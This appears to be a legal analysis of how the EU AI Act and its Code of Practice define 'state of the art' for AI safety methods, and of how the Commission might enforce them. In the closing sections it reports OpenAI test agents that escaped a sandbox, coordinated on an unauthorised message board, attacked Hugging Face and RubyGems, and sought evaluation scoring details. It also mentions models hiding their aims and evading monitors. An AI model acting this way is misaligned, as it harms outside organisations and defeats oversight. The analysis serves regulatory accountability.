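Article 8(1) refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which practically excludes secret methods, since people can't acknowledge a method they have never heard of. The details of a known method can stay private, though. Practitioners may agree that a hiring tool should remove hidden text from CVs before the model processes them, even if each vendor keeps its exact detection rules secret.

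Best practice in the Code only has to be "accepted amongst providers", so knowledge of it can stay within the industry. Competitors learn about each other's methods when staff change jobs, or when companies take part in joint studies or hire the same outside evaluators. A method could become best practice before any academic knew about it, and a company new to the market might not know about it either. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues doesn't specify how many providers must accept a method, or how a newcomer could find out that they had.

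The Code's "state of the art" is the hardest case, because the work at the "forefront" of a field may well be known only inside a single company. The Code's definition does not mention publication, although one could argue that the forefront of research normally consists of work that other researchers can read and build on.

### Commission v United Kingdom

The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned a 1985 directive on defective products. The directive made producers liable for the damage their defective products caused, even if they were not at fault. Under Article 7(e), however, a producer escaped liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the "state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect.

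The United Kingdom had worded this defence differently in its own statute, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that a company could then escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions, which would turn strict liability into liability for negligence. The British government replied that its courts had to interpret the statute in line with the directive anyway.

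The Court held that, under the directive, a producer cannot rely on the practices and safety standards of its industry, because the relevant knowledge includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge". What the producer actually knew is also irrelevant, since the law presumes that it was informed. But the Court found it implicit in the directive's wording that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. It left national courts to decide what "accessible" means in each case. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute wrongly.

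Advocate General Tesauro had advised the Court that a single expert's warning is enough to defeat the defence, even if all other experts disagree, because the danger is then no longer unforeseeable. But he also considered how widely the research had circulated. He contrasted a study by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal with the Commission's example of similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for not knowing about the Chinese study. The Court did not expressly approve this passage.

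An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, later suggested a different example, unpublished research that a company keeps within its own laboratory. He was deciding *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, in which 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products sued the suppliers. He pointed out that Manchuria would be a bad example if the region happened to be renowned for the product in question. The decision did not depend on these remarks, so they have little authority as precedent, but his example fits the position of AI developers much better than the Manchurian journal does.

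### How far does the reasoning carry over?

The ruling concerns another law, so a court would not have to apply it to the AI Act, but it is still a strong argument by comparison. The directive's formula is one of the strictest in EU law, as it covers findings that no company in the industry yet uses. If this formula leaves out inaccessible knowledge, it would be odd for a milder one to include it. Fairness also supports excluding such knowledge. The directive only decides who pays for an injury, whereas the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the AI Act. It is harder to justify punishing a company for ignorance it could not have avoided than making it compensate a victim.

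The comparison works better for tests than for safeguards, because Article 7(e) concerns knowledge that would reveal a defect. A test that shows whether a model hides its aims provides such knowledge, while a training method that stops the model from hiding them is a remedy. On the Advocate General's reasoning, a producer that could foresee the danger loses the defence, whether or not it knew of a remedy. The Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk has a similar effect, since a company that knows its model deceives people cannot justify releasing it by arguing that the only remedy is a rival's secret method.

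Accessibility is also a matter of degree, because companies often announce a method without explaining it. If a court followed the Advocate General and asked what information could realistically reach a competitor, the results might look like this:

| What outsiders can find out | What a competitor should do |
|---|---|
| A full description, with code | Use the method or one as good, or explain why it is unsuitable |
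| The idea and the results, but not the details | Consider developing its own version |
| Only that the method exists | Follow further publications |
| Nothing | Nothing |

The Manchurian example is partly out of date. A company that builds language models can translate any paper in seconds, so language alone would be a poor excuse. The paper could still be hard to find if it appeared only in a small printed journal.

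None of this excuses the inventor, who has access to its own method. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with no exception for unpublished tests. If a company's secret test shows that its model misbehaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, the company must still report the result even if the standard tests found no misbehavior.

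### Who sees what

The AI Office sees much more than the public does:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Full text, by the time the model goes on the market | A summary, where necessary |
| Detailed descriptions of evaluations and safeguards, and reasons for choosing particular methods | On request | Nothing |

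Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. The signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim version. That version must give the reasons for considering the risks acceptable and cover any changes that affect how well safeguards work in general, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

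The full report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Signatories must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The Office can therefore follow how methods change at all the signatories, which no competitor can do.

The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so a company may decide that a summary is unnecessary. If it publishes one, it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary of a Model Report only has to describe the safeguards at a high level. A competitor might learn from it that a company monitors its model's internal activity, but not how.

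Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets. The Code's recitals confirm that this covers Model Reports.

### Judging one company by another's secret

Suppose the AI Office learns from Company A's Model Report about a new test that detects deceptive models the usual tests miss. Company B still uses the usual tests and doesn't know about A's. Could the Office find B's evaluations out of date because of A's test?

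The procedure would make this awkward. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs access to the evidence in such cases. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). B would receive every document the Commission mentioned in its preliminary findings, but with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could read the full versions, and they could not tell B the contents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents even from these advisers.

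B would therefore have to defend itself through people who understood A's test but could not describe it to B. These people could use what they learned only in those proceedings and related ones, so B could not adopt the test afterwards. It would be strange to penalise B for lacking a method that the law forbids it to copy from the evidence.

The regulation allows the Commission to disclose and use "information necessary to prove an infringement". This helps the Commission prove facts, such as the existence of A's test or how well it works, but it doesn't determine whether the law required B to use a test it could not have known about. If only accessible methods count as the state of the art, B did not infringe by failing to use A's test.

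English medicines law provides a partial parallel. Mondaq's *The Select Committee on Health's Report on NICE Confidentiality Concerns* describes a case in which the House of Lords allowed the medicines regulator to consult the drug maker Smith Kline & French's confidential data when a maker of generic drugs applied to sell an essentially similar product. A regulator can evidently use one company's secret in a decision about another without publishing it. But in that case the secret helped the generic maker, which did not have to defend itself against evidence it couldn't see.

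A better option is for the AI Office to tell all signatories that the usual tests miss a certain kind of deceptive model, without explaining how A discovered this. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office when they identify risks. B could then no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. It might have to update its Model Report, because the warning would suggest that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. It could develop its own test, ask A for a licence, or allow a wider safety margin.

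Even a general warning might reveal something about A's research, so the Office would have to word it carefully. The Office could also use what it learned from A to ask B better questions.

### How private practice is becoming known

Outside assessors have recently gained much deeper access to two of the leading developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and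 request delays.

METR works with both companies, so it is well placed to notice when they independently rely on the same unpublished method. Such shared reliance is useful evidence of what providers accept among themselves. But METR may be unable to publish that evidence, because a company might redact the method. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic showed that redactions can remove the evidence that assessors found most informative.

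The AI Office is also trying to decide who counts as a good assessor. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications to the scoring system and criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office published its response in October and said its views might change as the field develops.

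A workshop in January 2027 will cover evaluators who work inside a company over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* says the workshop is for exchanging views on the "current state of the art" in such evaluations. The AI Office asks what these evaluators should have access to, for example internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and early notice of new training methods. It also asks when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions. If readers knew that a redaction concerned a monitor's error rate, for example, they would at least know what to ask the company.

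Secrecy affects the assessors too. Much of their best work may be covered by confidentiality agreements, and the Office asks how it could take such work into account when judging their expertise. Otherwise, an assessor with an excellent but unpublished record would look less qualified than one who had published a few ordinary studies.

The Commission can also look outside the AI industry. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the part of the Code that concerns responsibility for risk within a company. According to its abstract, the report interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, notes how it reflects best practices in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into recommendations and a checklist. This works for governance because other industries also have risk committees and internal auditors,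 and much of their practice is public, but no older industry has a test for deceptive models that the Commission could borrow.

### Do companies define their own standard?

The criticism that providers write the standard they are judged by is largely accurate for best practice, since under the glossary's definition, providers' acceptance makes a practice "best". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, goes further, arguing that companies present value judgements as technical findings and that the AI Office can't contest choices it doesn't recognise as choices.

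Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The company had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task during a test of its abilities, it was unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating what the model can do but avoids missing a dangerous ability. Martino Lena considers this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but points out that nothing in OpenAI's published account distinguishes it from a technical choice.

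She also points out that OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Another company might have drawn the line earlier, and there is no published standard for deciding which company would be right. She argues that better science will not automatically close this gap, because science alone cannot settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation.

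Part of the charge is overstated. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations and elicited the model's capabilities, so a signatory could not simply conceal a decision to count refusals as successes. But the Code does not require the signatory to label that decision a value judgement, and the public may never see it.

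If each company keeps its best methods secret, competitors cannot accept them as best practice, which then includes only the methods that companies share. This lowers the standard for the whole industry. An individual company may still have an incentive to publish a good method it already uses, because doing so could oblige its rivals to catch up.

Martino Lena proposes that the regulator own a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which companies have to make such value judgements. Providers would place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The Office could then see which positions were common and ask the outliers for their reasons, without prescribing the answers. For example, it could see at once which companies counted refusals as successes, which counted them as failures, and which retested the model without its refusal training. However, companies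 might learn to fill in the categories with standard phrases, and a common position could still be unsafe.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps someone with dangerous biological work. It also recommends linking capability thresholds to named responses, so that the Office knows in advance what a company will do when its model reaches a threshold.

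The size of a reported improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose two companies each report that their model raised novices' success at a laboratory task by ten percentage points. The first compared them with novices who could search the internet, and the second with people who had no help. If internet access alone is worth eight points, the second model added at most about two points to what a search engine offers. A standard format would show this difference without either company having to reveal the task.

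Such a format for alignment would first need an agreed unit, and the existing studies of cheating count different things. Some of GovAI's recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy makes safeguards work better. An attacker who knows exactly which phrases a filter looks for can avoid them. Models also learn from text on the internet, so published test questions or a detailed description of a monitor could end up in the training data of the models being tested or monitored.

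The commercial argument is weaker but still reasonable. A company that has spent a year developing a safety method has less reason to start on another if rivals can copy the first immediately. The recitals of the Code encourage companies to advance the state of the art, and allow for agreements to share information about risks while protecting sensitive information. But they also suggest that better and more efficient methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", and other companies can't adopt a method they don't know about.

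Secrecy also makes mistakes in a method harder to find. Outsiders catch errors that inventors miss, but they can't reproduce a result from a method they haven't seen. A company can reduce this problem by giving its materials securely to the AI Office, as the Code allows. The Office then needs enough skilled staff to repeat the work, or independent experts who are willing to keep the method secret.

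In many cases, a company could publish the general method and its error rates while keeping the sensitive details private. Encryption works similarly, since anyone can study the algorithm while the key stays secret. Competitors could then build their own versions of the method, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why they had not. This separation is harder when the idea itself is sensitive, for example when just knowing what a monitor measures would help a model evade it.

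## How would the Commission or a court decide that a provider fell short?

To penalise a provider, the Commission has to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The AI Office's reading of a Model Report isn't enough on its own. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts. No court has yet ruled on "state of the art" in the Act. The first case may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

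### Four powers over general-purpose models

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request measures, up to withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
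| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

A request under Article 91 can cover the documentation the Act requires and any additional information the Commission needs, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a formal discussion with the provider, called a "structured dialogue".

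An evaluation under Article 92 can give the European Commission much deeper access to a model than outside testers usually get. Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (parameters) and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret so that the provider cannot train its next model on them.

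Finding suitable experts may be harder. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often have such contracts. A contract does not automatically exclude them, and the Commission can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly.

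The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the provision for such requests does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request mitigation measures, the Commission needs an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It therefore cannot tell a provider to adopt a better alignment method just because competitors use one. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is not expressly tied to an evaluation, but the principle of proportionality would make a recall hard to defend without solid evidence.

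During the structured dialogue, the provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A binding commitment to test every sandbox before use, for example, would be much easier to enforce than a general reference to the state of the art.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without going through all these steps. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the evidence must at first sight show an infringement.

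Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider without proving anything about the state of the art if the provider gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

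Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. A request for information restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation.

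### What signing the Code changes

The Code gives a signatory a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55, but it does not protect the signatory from investigation. Not every departure from the Code breaks the law. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, so it would have to show that breaking a commitment in the Code also breached a duty in the Act, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

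Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine. It indicated in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that these commitments could reduce the fine. But signing also gives the Commission specific commitments to check. A signatory that promised a particular safeguard and did not provide it would struggle to claim it had not known what to do.

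A provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access. Although Meta, for example, would not have to use the Code's definition of "state of the art", it would have to explain what its own tests detect and why this satisfies Article 55. A company that used a different method for finding deceptive behaviour could do this by testing both methods on the same set of deliberately flawed models.

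The AI Office seems to expect such preparation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office assumed in these requests that providers had either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents providers in their dealings with the Office. This approach could in practice make the voluntary Code the standard for all providers. A non-signatory could still object in court if the Commission treated a difference from the Code as an infringement in itself.

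### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

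Reports differed on whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that in mid-September the Commission had still not said whether the two companies had received one.

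By October, however, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, and it had sent them formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed the requests, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reports most likely conflict because neither company was in the August round and both received requests later.

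The Commission's questions show what it considers relevant. Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

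OpenAI had also notified the EU of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report about OpenAI agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but it would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's management reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the story.

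On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December.

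The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all AI safety staff in the AI Office. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even with this help, the Office could not closely investigate all the companies it has questioned. In an open letter, three civil society organisations asked EU leaders to build up the capacity to verify what providers declare.

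### Who has to prove what?

The closest ruling on the burden of proof concerns data protection. In 2019 hackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's tax authority and published data on more than six million people. One of those people claimed compensation for her fear that someone would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the breach alone showed that the authority's security had been inadequate.

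In Case C-340/21, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a data breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, so some risk will remain. A court has to examine what the measures were and how the organisation applied them, in light of the risks, the state of the art and the cost. It cannot assume that an expert report is always necessary and sufficient proof.

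But the Court also held that the tax authority, as the controller of the data, had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court based this on the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which a controller must be able to show that it complies.

The first part of the ruling applies well to the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and no known safeguard removes them completely. An incident is a reason to examine a provider's safeguards, and a serious one may be strong evidence that they were inadequate, but an incident does not by itself prove that the provider fell short.

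The second part is harder to apply to the AI Act, which has no general principle of accountability like the GDPR's. C-340/21 was also about compensation, while Article 101 is about fines. In competition cases, where the Commission also imposes large fines, it has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. A court would probably apply the same rule here. The Commission would then have to show what the state of the art was at the time, and that the provider intentionally or negligently fell short of it.

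An authority can prove negligence without showing that the company knew it was breaking the law. In another GDPR case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court held that it is enough for a fine that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. A provider could not escape a fine merely because its managers had never read Article 55. It could more plausibly argue that specialists disagreed about the right test and that it had chosen a respectable one.

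The provider still has to supply much of the evidence, even though the Commission formally bears the burden of proof. Signatories must record their reasons for choosing particular methods, and non-signatories must demonstrate their alternative means of compliance. If a company cannot produce any record of why it thought a sandbox was secure, the Commission can treat the missing record as evidence of poor risk management. The company would then need to offer a convincing explanation.

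### How closely would the EU courts check a technical judgement?

A provider could challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In technically complex cases, EU judges usually leave the authority some discretion. They ask whether it made a manifest error, rather than deciding for themselves which of two scientific opinions is right.

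This review can still be demanding. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything the authority needed to consider, and whether it supports the authority's conclusions. A Commission decision could fail this test if it relied on one evaluation of a model and ignored a better one with the opposite result.

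The authority must also have had the necessary expertise. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused, because it considered a European microscope equivalent. The Court found the refusal invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the scientific fields in which the university would use the instrument. To judge a method for detecting deceptive models, the AI Office would similarly need people who understood that method, on its own staff or from outside.

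The courts have wider powers over fines, because Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them. The Court has also held in competition cases that judges may not use the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the facts and the law. A court could therefore accept the Commission's finding that a test was outdated but reduce the fine because the provider had honestly tried to follow a confusing standard.

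### Is "state of the art" clear enough to support a fine?

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The EU courts also apply this principle to competition fines, and derive from it a requirement that the law be foreseeable. A provider could object that, without a definition or an official list, a duty to follow the "state of the art" does not meet this requirement.

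The objection would probably fail as an attack on the phrase as a whole. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a price-fixing cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it. It expected particular care from professionals who are used to assessing the risks of their activity. The developers of the most capable AI models employ lawyers and leading researchers, so a court would expect similar care from them. Competition law also relies on open terms such as "abuse", which decisions and judgments have made more precise over time.

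The objection is much stronger in individual cases. Any developer can foresee that it must check whether a supposedly isolated agent can reach the internet. But a developer would find it harder to foresee that the Commission will demand a particular method for detecting hidden goals while specialists still disagree about whether that method is reliable. Non-signatories face a further difficulty because the Code ranks the state of the art above best practice, and the Act contains no such ranking.

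The Commission could deal with a borderline case by finding an infringement without imposing a fine. It did this in 2014, when it found that Motorola had abused its patents but did not fine the company because there was no EU case law on the question and national courts had disagreed. All providers would learn from such a decision what the Commission expected, and the Commission could more easily justify a later fine for the same failing.

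### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. An investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers, although early news reports had described an attempt to cheat.

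#### Does the Act cover a test inside the company?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are on the market. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers the incident. On their reading, the Commission would have no more power over a failed laboratory test than over any other unfinished product.

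The exclusion applies only before a model goes on sale. Stan reports that two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for Sol merely because it was testing the model again. OpenAI would have a much stronger argument for a model it had not yet released.

Even for an unreleased model, the Commission would have some arguments that the provider fell short. Article 55(1)(b) also covers risks from a model's development. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computation threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will. This can happen during training, so some duties must begin before release. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

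These provisions do not override Article 2(8), so a court would have to read them together. It could hold that providers must plan for risks from development, but that Article 2(8) still excludes each individual test. This would leave a large gap, since an unreleased model can attack outsiders just as a released one can. But the legislators wrote the exclusion broadly, and a court would be reluctant to narrow it in a case about a fine.

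#### Which parts of the Code are relevant?

The Code, which OpenAI has signed, covers internal use as well as sale. The incident involves loss of control and cyber offence, two of the risks that every signatory must assess. It raises questions about whether OpenAI had good grounds to consider these risks acceptable (Measure 4.2), whether its safeguards and sandboxes were adequate (Measure 5.1 and Appendix 4), and whether the evaluation itself was sound (Measure 3.2).

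Commitment 9 also requires reports of serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must file its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A serious incident is one of the grounds for updating the Model Report.

Only Measure 3.2 directly applies the state-of-the-art standard to this incident. It matters because agents that learn how an evaluation is scored can aim for a high score instead of behaving as they otherwise would. If OpenAI had used the affected results in a Model Report without correcting for this, the evaluation could be challenged under Article 55(1)(a). The sandbox's weakness falls under the less exact requirement that safeguards be "appropriate".

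#### What evidence would decide the case?

Under the reasoning in C-340/21, the Commission would need evidence of what OpenAI did before and during the test, and could not rely on the break-in alone.

| Subject | Would suggest that OpenAI fell short | Would suggest that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Comparable developers used stronger barriers for agents with similar skills | Skilled testers had tried to break the sandbox and failed |
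| Earlier incidents | OpenAI knew of an earlier escape and left its defences unchanged | It had no warning, or had strengthened its defences |
| Monitoring | Nobody watched the agents, or staff ignored alarms | Staff noticed the attack early and stopped it |
| Risk assessment | OpenAI never considered that agents might work together | It considered this and had good reasons to expect the barriers to hold |

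The monitoring evidence is especially important because there were so many agents. Suppose a weak monitor had only a 1% chance of noticing each of the 700 attacking agents. If these chances were independent, the monitor would have had about a 0.09% chance (0.99^700) of missing all of them. They were probably not independent, because similar agents may avoid detection in the same way. Still, a complete absence of alarms would need explaining, and so would alarms that nobody followed up.

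OpenAI's best argument on isolation is that the agents reached the internet through a "zero-day", a flaw in another company's software for which no fix existed. A developer cannot repair a flaw it does not know about. But security specialists expect unknown flaws, so they use several barriers. The Commission would have to establish whether one flaw was enough to defeat the whole sandbox, and whether other developers would have accepted such a design for agents that were good at hacking.

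An earlier incident may also have made the danger foreseeable. In September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If OpenAI knew about the attack before July, it could hardly claim that an escape during testing was unforeseeable. If it learned of the attack only from the researchers, the attack would be weak evidence of negligence in July, but would raise the question of why the company had not noticed it.

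There is a reasonable case for either answer. In favor of finding that OpenAI fell short, it built the agents, gave them their task and chose the sandbox, whereas the attackers in C-340/21 were outsiders whom the tax authority could not control. The safeguard that failed was meant to contain the agents, and hundreds of them took part. Against such a finding, no accepted standard prescribed how to isolate over a thousand capable agents, and the Code calls for developers to test dangerous skills in a closed environment. A finding based only on the outcome could make companies test less, or test weaker versions of their models.

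The Commission would also have to show that the matter concerned systemic risk in the EU, which may be why it asked whether the breaches affected organisations based there.

OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 in July, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to impose fines, did not apply until 2 August. Fining the company for the break-in itself, which ended before then, would probably also conflict with the rule against retroactive penalties. The Commission could still fine it for a failure that continued after that date, such as leaving the same weakness in its sandboxes. It could also request measures under Article 93 to reduce a present risk, since these would not be a punishment for past conduct.
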